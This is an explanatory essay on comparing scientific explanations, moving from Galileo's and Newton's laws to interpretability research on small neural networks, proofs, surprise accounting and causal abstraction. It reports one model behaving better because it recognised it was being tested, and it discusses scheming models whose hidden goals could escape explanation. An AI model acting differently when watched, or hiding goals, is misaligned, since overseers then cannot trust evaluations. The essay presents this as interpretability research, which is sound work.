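Philosophers have tried to work out how to compare explanations when each has an advantage the other lacks, as with the coset account and the clock formula for modular addition. A falling stone is a good first example, because physics has two laws for it and we know exactly where they differ.

If we ignore the air, Galileo's law relates the height h in metres from which a stone falls to the time t in seconds that it takes: h = 4.9t². From 20 metres, the stone takes 2.02 seconds. Newton's law of gravitation gives almost exactly the same time. But Galileo's law treats the acceleration due to gravity, g, as a constant 9.8 m/s², whereas in Newton's law it depends on the planet's mass M and the distance r from its centre:

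g = GM/r²

G is a constant of nature, but g varies with height and is about 11% lower at 400 km than at the ground. Without air resistance, a stone dropped from that height would take 300 seconds to land, whereas Galileo's law gives 286. On Mars, which has about a tenth of the Earth's mass and half its radius, Newton's law gives a g of 3.7 m/s², so a fall of 20 metres takes 3.3 seconds. Galileo's law has no term for the planet, so we cannot use it to predict the time of that fall.

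### Depth as a range of changes

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use this example to define explanatory depth. They call a generalization *invariant* under a change if it still holds after someone makes that change. A generalization that is invariant under a wider range of changes lets us answer more "what if" questions correctly and supports deeper explanations.

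A law can gain range by covering more values of a variable it already contains, as special relativity extends Newton's laws of motion to higher speeds. It can also gain range by including something an earlier law took for granted, as Newton's law does with the planet's mass and radius. Hitchcock and Woodward think this second kind is perhaps the most fundamental, because it shows what else the result depends on.

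The range cannot consist of scattered values. A formula could agree with Galileo's law at 5, 10 and 20 metres and be far off in between. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a formula to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day. They require a law to hold for all values close to the actual one. An explanation that matched a network only on the inputs someone happened to test would fail this requirement.

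They also count only changes to the object we are explaining, not how many other objects the law covers. By this standard, the coset account does not explain a particular network more deeply just because it also describes hundreds of others.

Deeper explanations are often more accurate, but not always. Suppose one person measures g at the equator, gets 9.78 m/s², and uses this value in Galileo's law. Another applies Newton's law to an idealized Earth, a perfect sphere that does not rotate, and gets 9.82. For stones dropped at the equator, the first person's g is more accurate by 0.4%, although the second person can answer far more questions. In this case physicists can make the deeper account as accurate, because they know how to add the Earth's bulge and rotation.

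Other sciences may not be able to do this. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine a formula that predicts a plant's height from the amounts of water and fertilizer it receives. A theory of plant physiology would cover many more conditions but might not reproduce the formula exactly in the conditions where the formula works. They think simple generalizations in biology and the social sciences are often more accurate in their own domains than deeper theories.

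### A peg, a board and too many atoms

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a circle an inch across and a square an inch high. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, passes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that each face of the peg measures 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is wider than the circle. In principle, a physicist could instead calculate the path of every atom in the peg and the board and deduce that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

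By Hitchcock and Woodward's definition, however, the laws governing the atoms seem to provide the deeper explanation, because they also cover what would happen if the peg were hot enough to soften, which the geometry does not. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, proposes measuring depth by the range of circumstances that an explanation identifies as leaving the result unchanged. The geometry does well by this measure because it shows that the peg would also have stuck if it had been made of oak or steel, which a calculation for one arrangement of atoms does not show.

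The two measures seem to capture different things we want to know. From Newton's law we learn that the planet's mass changes the time of the fall and that the stone's mass does not, as long as the stone is much lighter than the planet. Part of the disagreement may also be about the people who use an explanation. In *Explanatory Power*, Saatsi (2022) separates a "factive" dimension, which concerns how an explanation relates to the world, from a "pragmatic" one, which concerns how it relates to its users. For example, the atomic account could be true in every detail and still be useless to someone handling the peg.

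### Whether every gain has a cost

Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, in *Dissecting Explanatory Power* (2010), distinguish five dimensions of explanatory power: how well an explanation survives changes in background conditions, how precisely it specifies the result, how accurate its claims are, how well it fits with other knowledge, and how easily people can reason with it. Newton's law survives more changes in background conditions than Galileo's and fits better with other knowledge, since it also explains tides and orbits, but Galileo's is easier to use. If these dimensions are separate, which explanation is better may depend on what we want it for.

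The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that such compromises are unavoidable, because a model of a population cannot be as general, realistic and precise as possible at once. A fisheries model can be realistic and precise about one stock of fish but not general. Simple equations for predators and prey give precise results for many species by leaving out much of their biology. Levins preferred to give up precision and use models that predict only whether a quantity rises or falls.

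Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a model can improve in one of these respects without getting worse in the others. If we add a term for a neglected factor and allow its coefficient to be zero, the new model covers everything the old one did and more. Newton's law improves on Galileo's in much this way. Michael Weisberg later defended a narrower version of the trade-off: when systems differ, a more precise statement applies to fewer of them. For example, "a fall of 20 metres takes between 2 and 4 seconds" is true on Earth, Venus and Mars, but "it takes 2.02 seconds" is true only on Earth.

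Levins's reasons were largely practical. A complete model of an ecosystem would have too many quantities to measure and equations that nobody could solve, and even a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us. In a small neural network, we can read every weight and calculate every output, but the full calculation is still too complicated to understand. Small networks are therefore good for measuring how much accuracy an explanation loses when it is made simple enough to understand.

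### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The researchers found a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 10, 20, 21, the number 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest. If the other three numbers are all 20, the 21 still gets 53%. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order left the average accuracy almost unchanged.

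Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove that the networks are accurate. Each proof is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it requires. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part does as much damage as it can. They wrote 102 kinds of proof, including these:

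| Kind of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about several parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof is essentially a trace for every possible input. The second uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the others. This proof is four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number. *Evaluating Explanations* treats tightness as a measure of accuracy and shortness as a measure of simplicity, so a good explanation makes a better combination of the two possible.

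A better understanding of the network can also tighten the guarantee without making the proof longer. Some quantities in these networks barely vary, so Gross and colleagues separated each quantity's average from the variation around it. Without this step, the third proof in the table would guarantee only 34.9%. They also compared guarantees across networks, using proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. The guarantees tended to be better for networks where this simplification was more accurate.

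### Why small errors ruin a proof

One shorter proof simplified the direct path, by which the last number in the sequence influences the output without going through the attention head. This path contributes almost nothing to the answers, but the guarantee fell to 0.0003% when the proof used a standard method to bound the resulting error. A better method of bounding the same error raised the guarantee back to 63%.

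Many small errors can cancel in practice even when there is no simple reason why they must. If 100 unrelated errors each move a score up or down by 0.01, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They call this problem *compounding structureless noise* and suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors stay small. The error limits that Yip and colleagues proved for modular addition were also far above the actual errors.

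A loose guarantee is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be right even if nobody can prove that the neglected details are harmless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes *heuristic explanations*, which treat neglected details as unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. For the networks that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

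### Counting surprises

ARC also needed a way to grade explanations that are not proofs. Its method, *surprise accounting*, adds the surprise that remains in a fact once we have an explanation to the surprises within the explanation itself. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as calling 256 coin tosses. The total falls as we notice patterns:

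| Patterns noticed so far | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last pattern completes the explanation. The two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them is always true, and the OR gate outputs "true". The third row reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the full explanation depends on it. The correction for the size of carbon dioxide molecules is also a necessary step that can look almost worthless by itself.

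The method also gives a reason to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. For a network that has only memorised a list of facts, ARC accepts that a lookup table may be the best explanation available.

### Finding the second-largest number

In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of ARC's test networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers set during training). Those ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.4, −1.1, 1.3, the correct answer is the first position. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one at a time and update the same few neurons after each one.

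| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

Hilton defines an explanation of a trained network as a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss, one deduced from the network's structure instead of from trying it on examples. In practice, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related. For a network that chooses among ten positions, a crude estimate is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. To be useful, an estimate should be at least as close to the truth as random testing that takes the same amount of computation. Testing the largest network in the table on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points, so an explanation that required as much computation would have to do at least as well.

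The ten-parameter network meets this standard easily. Its inputs fall into six regions, and in each one the network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. In four of the regions, the comparison always gives the right answer. In the other two, the multiples would have to be equal for it to always be right, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. The network is therefore wrong when the two numbers are very nearly tied. ARC used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of selection during training.

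ARC also built by hand a version that never makes a mistake. After it reads both numbers, its neurons have the same activations as in the two-neuron network for distance, but its output depends on which of them is larger.

Checking every region becomes impractical as networks grow, because the number of regions increases exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries, which allow one check to cover several similar regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as random testing.

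For the 432-parameter network, even this was not enough, so the researchers looked for features. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, one neuron approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons help track the largest number when one particular number is left out. Such features are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest.

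ARC used ten features of this kind to build a 22-neuron network that was 99% accurate. But this handmade network is only a how-possibly explanation of the trained network, which has 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections to interpret in the same way, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade one. ARC also had no account of how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up. In January 2026, Hilton wrote that matching random testing on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

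An explanation defined as an estimate of a single number may seem to lack depth, since a lucky guess could give the right accuracy. ARC guards against this by adding noise to the weights and checking whether the method also estimates the accuracy of the altered networks. The test therefore covers what would have happened if the weights had been different, much as Newton's law can be used to predict what would happen if the planet were different. Hitchcock and Woodward would recognize it as a test of range, although it still concerns only average performance.

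### The pragmatic and ambitious visions

Hilton released the networks during a dispute over whether researchers should try to understand networks fully. Neel Nanda, who led the first study of modular addition, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It would instead judge its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems on today's models that resemble the safety problems it expects later.

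Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become better at recognizing that it was in a test. When researchers took the difference between the model's activations for two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the tests had been misleading. Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

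Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without knowing when it will fail again. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and he argues that a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if we know why it works.

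In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks easier to explain by training transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a particular task did not require. They report that about six neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as one that had previously required more than two dozen whole attention heads. But these are new networks, so the circuits do not directly explain the networks people already use. Gao and colleagues also concede that the method is probably too expensive for training the most capable models.

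Proponents of the pragmatic and ambitious visions value depth differently. The direction that researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is like a measurement of g at the equator. It worked where they needed it, but they can't use it to predict how the next model will behave. Gao wants something closer to Newton's law. Google DeepMind replies that such knowledge still seems far out of reach for large networks, and that researchers who lack a practical test easily fool themselves about their progress.

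*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that practical tests gradually replace understanding as the goal because the methods that score well are the ones that survive. But a proxy task can test understanding. For instance, Google DeepMind suggests using an explanation to find a small change to a prompt that will predictably alter the model's behaviour. An explanation that passed many varied tests of this kind would have some depth, whatever its developers had set out to find.

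ARC does not fully take either side. Hilton thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

### Rare failures

Whether an explanation can leave out unusual cases depends on what we want it for. "The head attends to the largest number and copies it" explains why the networks that Gross and colleagues trained are nearly always right, but taken literally, it implies that they are always right. On average, each network is wrong on about 13,000 sequences, because the head does not always follow this rule. For example, it does not reliably copy the six or seven smallest numbers. ARC's explanation of the ten-parameter network accounts for the network's errors only because it keeps a mismatch of one part in 2,000. Rounding that mismatch away would simplify the explanation and hardly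 change the predicted accuracy, but the explanation would then predict no failures.

This matters most when a rare failure is dangerous. Suppose a network does something harmful on one input in a million. If we test it on 10,000 random inputs, we have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. We would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, and that would apply only to inputs like those we tested. An explanation that predicts average accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points could leave out the failure just as easily.

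ARC has considered starting with an explanation of a network's general performance and then adjusting it to focus on the rare inputs that matter. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the initial explanation will include what we need. A model that schemes, behaving well while it pursues hidden goals, may perform no differently on its training task, so an explanation of its performance need not include the scheming.

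Proofs avoid this problem in principle because they cover every input, but a loose proof does not reveal the failures. The 95.3% guarantee allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, about 60 times the actual number. Heuristic explanations give better estimates by assuming that there is no pattern where nobody has found one. This assumption is reasonable for accidental noise, but it would miss a hidden rule that applies only to rare inputs. ARC therefore wants to search thoroughly for such patterns, and expects to develop the explanation while the network is still training, so that the explanation can account for behaviour that someone has planted.

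How much of a network we need to explain depends on whether we are looking for something specific. In a discussion of *Sparsify*, a research agenda for interpretability, one commenter guessed that detecting when a model's deception circuits are active might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network. But a reader of Gao's essay pointed out that we can't be certain of any answer about a network without also showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. We can monitor a known deception circuit without explaining the rest of the network, but to establish that the network contains no deception, we have to account for the rest too.

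## Small logic networks: when several explanations fit equally well

Several different explanations of a network can each predict every output correctly. In networks of a few neurons that compute logical functions, researchers can list and count these explanations. They must first define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their definition on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm describes a network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we change a value inside the network, run the network, and translate what happens into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. In symbols:

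τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here Nᵢ is the network after an intervention i, A_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention, and τ maps the network's values to the algorithm's.

### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists have long used a task in which an animal or a child sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do it if given symbols to help them, but pigeons have not succeeded. One algorithm for the task uses three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The first two gates each check one pair, and the third checks whether their results are equal.

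Geiger and colleagues built a small network that follows this algorithm. Its four inputs are each 0 or 1. The first layer is two copies of the two-neuron network for distance, one for each pair. Let p be the sum of the first copy's activations and q the sum of the second's, so that each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it differs. The second layer has four neurons, which hold p − q and q − p (with negative results set to zero), p, and q. The last neuron gives the first two a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of −0.99:

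output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Output | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Alike |
| 1, 0 and 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| 1, 0 and 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Alike |

Under the translation, the first pair matches if the first two neurons are equal, and likewise for the second pair. An output of 0 means "alike", and any output above 0 means "not alike".

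To test the algorithm, we can run the network on the second row of the table and record the first two activations, 1 and 0. We then run it on the first row, but replace the first two activations with the recorded values. The output changes from 0 to 0.01. The corresponding change in the algorithm, setting "the first pair matches" to false, also changes the answer from "alike" to "not alike". The network and the algorithm agree in this way for all 256 combinations of two inputs, so the algorithm is an *exact abstraction* of the network.

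The algorithm and the network agree exactly only for some interventions. If we force both of the first two neurons to 1, they are equal, so the translation treats the first pair as matching. If the second pair also matches, the algorithm outputs "alike", but the network outputs 0.02, meaning "not alike". No input puts both neurons at 1, and Geiger and colleagues' definition covers only interventions that use values some input can produce, so it excludes this case.

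### Close weights and close algorithms

Suppose we change the two weights of −0.99 to −1.01, a difference of about 2%. When exactly one pair matches, the last neuron's total becomes 1 − 1.01, or −0.01, which it sets to zero. The output is now 0 for every input, so the answer is always "alike", and 8 of the 16 answers are wrong.

Setting the same two weights to 0 changes them far more, but all 16 answers stay right. The output is then 1 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. The network can therefore get the answers right without the neurons that hold p and q.

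Ignoring weak interactions between gas molecules causes only small errors in the predicted pressure. But the algorithm for pairs depends on whether the output exceeds zero, and the network's outputs lie very close to zero. So the algorithm may fail to describe the network even when the errors in the weights or the raw output are small.

Trained networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of combinations of two inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. For "the first pair matches", it is 100% in the original network. It is 50% in the network with weights of −1.01, because that network always answers "alike" and the algorithm gives that answer in half of the 256 combinations. An algorithm that scores high but below 100% is an *approximate abstraction*.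 Because the score is an average, it doesn't show which inputs or interventions cause the disagreement.

An approximate abstraction may explain more than an exact one. Suppose a trained network makes a single mistake, treating one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly, but the mistake would then count as correct behavior. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair, which may be why it gave a wrong answer.

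### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests that interpretability researchers use rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively in two ways.

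One search started with circuits. It ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. On average, 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, about 45,500 in all.

In the other search, they began with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

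Some of these explanations hardly conflict, because a circuit with an unnecessary neuron and the same circuit without it can both correctly describe how the network produces its answer. Others do conflict. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in a second XOR network, which show where the disagreements come from.

One source of competing explanations is the decision to describe neurons as logic gates. One neuron in this circuit has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when they differ. A gate has only two output values, so an interpretation needs a threshold to divide these three levels into two groups. The neuron detects "not both 1" if the threshold is between the lower two levels, and "the inputs differ" if it is between the upper two. Each interpretation idealizes the neuron by rounding three levels to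 two, and nothing in the activations favours one way of rounding.

The other source is combinations of neuron values that never occur. On one account, a neuron represents "the inputs are equal", and the output neuron reverses it. On another, the output neuron also requires "not both 1". These accounts disagree only when the neurons indicate that the inputs differ and that both are 1. No input can produce this combination, but an intervention can. If we run the network on 1 and 1 but copy in the "equal" neuron's value from a run on 0 and 1, the first account predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0.

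The circuit-first search did not use interventions, so they can eliminate some of its 45,500 interpretations. They cannot eliminate any of the 159 matches from the other search, because those matches had already passed every intervention in Méloux and colleagues' measure. Several incompatible explanations therefore fit all the evidence equally well, which philosophers and statisticians call *non-identifiability*.

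When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 circuits that worked.

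### Translations that fit any algorithm

In the hand-built network for pairs, each step of the algorithm has its own neurons. But when researchers trained a network on the same task, they could not find a group of neurons for "the first pair matches". They found a direction for it after *rotating* the activations, which means describing them by a new set of directions rather than by individual neurons.

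Geiger and colleagues use an artificial circuit to show what can go wrong if a translation is allowed to do more than this. One part of the circuit checks whether the first pair matches. Another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No part checks the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value, so a translation can define "the second pair matches" that way. The three-gate algorithm then counts as an abstraction of the circuit, as long as an intervention may replace the rule a part follows as well as its value.

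Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if translations may be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it. A complicated enough translation can then act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, look up what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer.

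In practice, researchers train the translation to make the network and the algorithm agree. Sutter and colleagues did this for a network meant to perform the pairs task on lists of numbers. With a flexible translation, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% even while the network's weights were still random. They also reached 100% on language models with random weights, for an algorithm that picks which of two names correctly completes a sentence. These models could not do the task, so the translation itself had learned to do it.

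The theorem shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. On the pairs task, even the flexible translation stayed near 50% for a third algorithm, which just copies the first item before working out the answer.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had left out the correction for testing thousands of places at once, to show what happens without it.

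*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. One example uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance. But when the researchers gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained new probes on each version, the probes on the original model did not do significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer.

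BERT may still represent sentiment. Some words are positive or negative by themselves, and traces of them remain even after a random calculation. If we compare the probes only with chance, we therefore credit the network with information that was already in the input. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, BERT's middle layers beat the random versions, though by much less than they beat chance.

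### Allowing only simple translations

The most direct way to avoid Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only *linear* translations, such as rotations. This restriction fits the widespread view that networks represent features as directions, and it gave more sensible results in their own experiments. One language model began to complete the sentences correctly about 3,000 steps into training. The linear translation's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the flexible translation fitted almost perfectly from the start.

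However, the restriction can rule out correct accounts. Some small networks that repeat a sequence of symbols record each symbol's position in the length of a vector instead of its direction, so a linear translation cannot separate the positions. Sutter and colleagues also admit they cannot say in general how much complexity is too much.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear translations can also fail in the opposite way. Imagine a language model with one direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a separate neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect in normal operation. Suppose the neuron is at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while the verb direction is at −1 for both, which gives a singular verb. If we copy the value along the diagonal halfway between these two directions from a sentence about the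 woman into one about the man, both coordinates rise by 3. The verb direction moves from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes plural. This result wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

The researchers call such a combination a *parasite feature*, and they found one in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, for a step the model might really use. When the model adds 27 and 64, it may record that it has to carry a one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. A translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation could produce such changes reliably. But when the researchers removed the two directions found this way, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as when they removed two random directions. Other parts of the model may have made up for the loss, so this is strong evidence, but not proof,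 that the model doesn't use those directions to carry. A correct account must agree with the model under intervention, but that agreement isn't sufficient, even when the translation is linear.

### Testing the account on new cases

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the translation between them is bizarre, because the translation still gives us a way to control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. We usually also want to know what a network will do on inputs we haven't tested. For example, if a child who has succeeded with shapes and faces really uses the three-gate algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart.

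The same test detects a translation that works as a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. A translation that captures how the network handles names should also work on names it wasn't trained on. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can use internal variables found with linear translations to predict whether a language model will succeed at unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging a price in Turkish lira.

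This seems the best single defence against accounts that the method itself creates, but it can't distinguish all rival accounts. Two accounts that differ only on combinations that no input produces will also agree on new inputs. A parasite feature can pass too, as Sutter and colleagues' did on examples they had kept out of training.

### Whether simplicity picks a winner

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by asking which has more *explanatory virtues*, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this idea to neural networks in *Evaluating Explanations*, prompted partly by a case in which two research groups published incompatible explanations of the same network. They first require an explanation to be about the network itself, to refer to things that really exist inside it, to trace causes step by step, and to be falsifiable. Among explanations that qualify,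 they give most weight to three virtues:

- *Simplicity*, which they measure by the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could produce it.
- *Fruitfulness*, or how well it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- Being *hard to vary*, which means that no small edit would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity.

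Fruitfulness is the test on new cases. The other two criteria, simplicity and being hard to vary, can fail to single out one explanation. Different measures of simplicity may give different results. The two accounts of the output neuron in the XOR circuit mention the same neurons, so they tie on neuron count, but the first has a shorter formula. Several explanations can also each be hard to vary. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor choosing the smallest circuits left a single explanation in their experiments.

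Preferring the simplest explanation can even lead us to a false one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two neurons each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. An explanation that mentions either neuron alone predicts the correct output for every input, as does one that mentions both. The two single-neuron explanations are the simplest, and we have no basis for choosing between them because the neurons are interchangeable. But if the input is 0 and we set the first neuron to 1, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that mentions only the second neuron predicts 0. Only the explanation with both neurons predicts the output correctly under every such intervention.

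Choosing the simplest explanation is safer when the remaining explanations differ only on cases we aren't asking about. If we only want to know how the XOR network handles its four inputs, the shorter formula for the output neuron is enough. If we also want to predict what happens when someone changes the network's activations, we should run an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results.

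### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. They would then report how uncertain the result is and, if several explanations fit equally well, include all of them instead of picking one.

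They would also run the same method on networks that cannot contain the proposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If a trained network were no different from 20 random ones, it would have the highest score of the 21 only about 5% of the time. A higher score than all 20 is therefore reasonable evidence that the method has found something produced by training. This comparison would reveal the flexible translations that worked on random networks. But it would not show that the explanation is right, because a parasite feature may also depend on directions that exist only after training.

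Sun and Toneva offer a more specific comparison, using networks whose algorithms are known. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, some by sorting the list and others by looking for duplicates, and built 100 transformers for each. They could tell the six algorithms apart by how similar the networks' internal representations were. On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting network and one duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. This kind of test can show that a trained network works more like one known algorithm than another, but the network may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

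### What counts as a how-actually explanation

Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any account that passes the relevant tests will do. But it matters for a how-actually explanation. An account that scores 100% under interventions is still only a how-possibly explanation if an incompatible account also scores 100%. To go further, researchers have to look for an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results, and check that the translation itself isn't producing the perfect score.

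*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each step happens. The evidence for an algorithm may therefore be stronger than the evidence for its location, so researchers should judge the two claims separately, as with the conductances and the particles in the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

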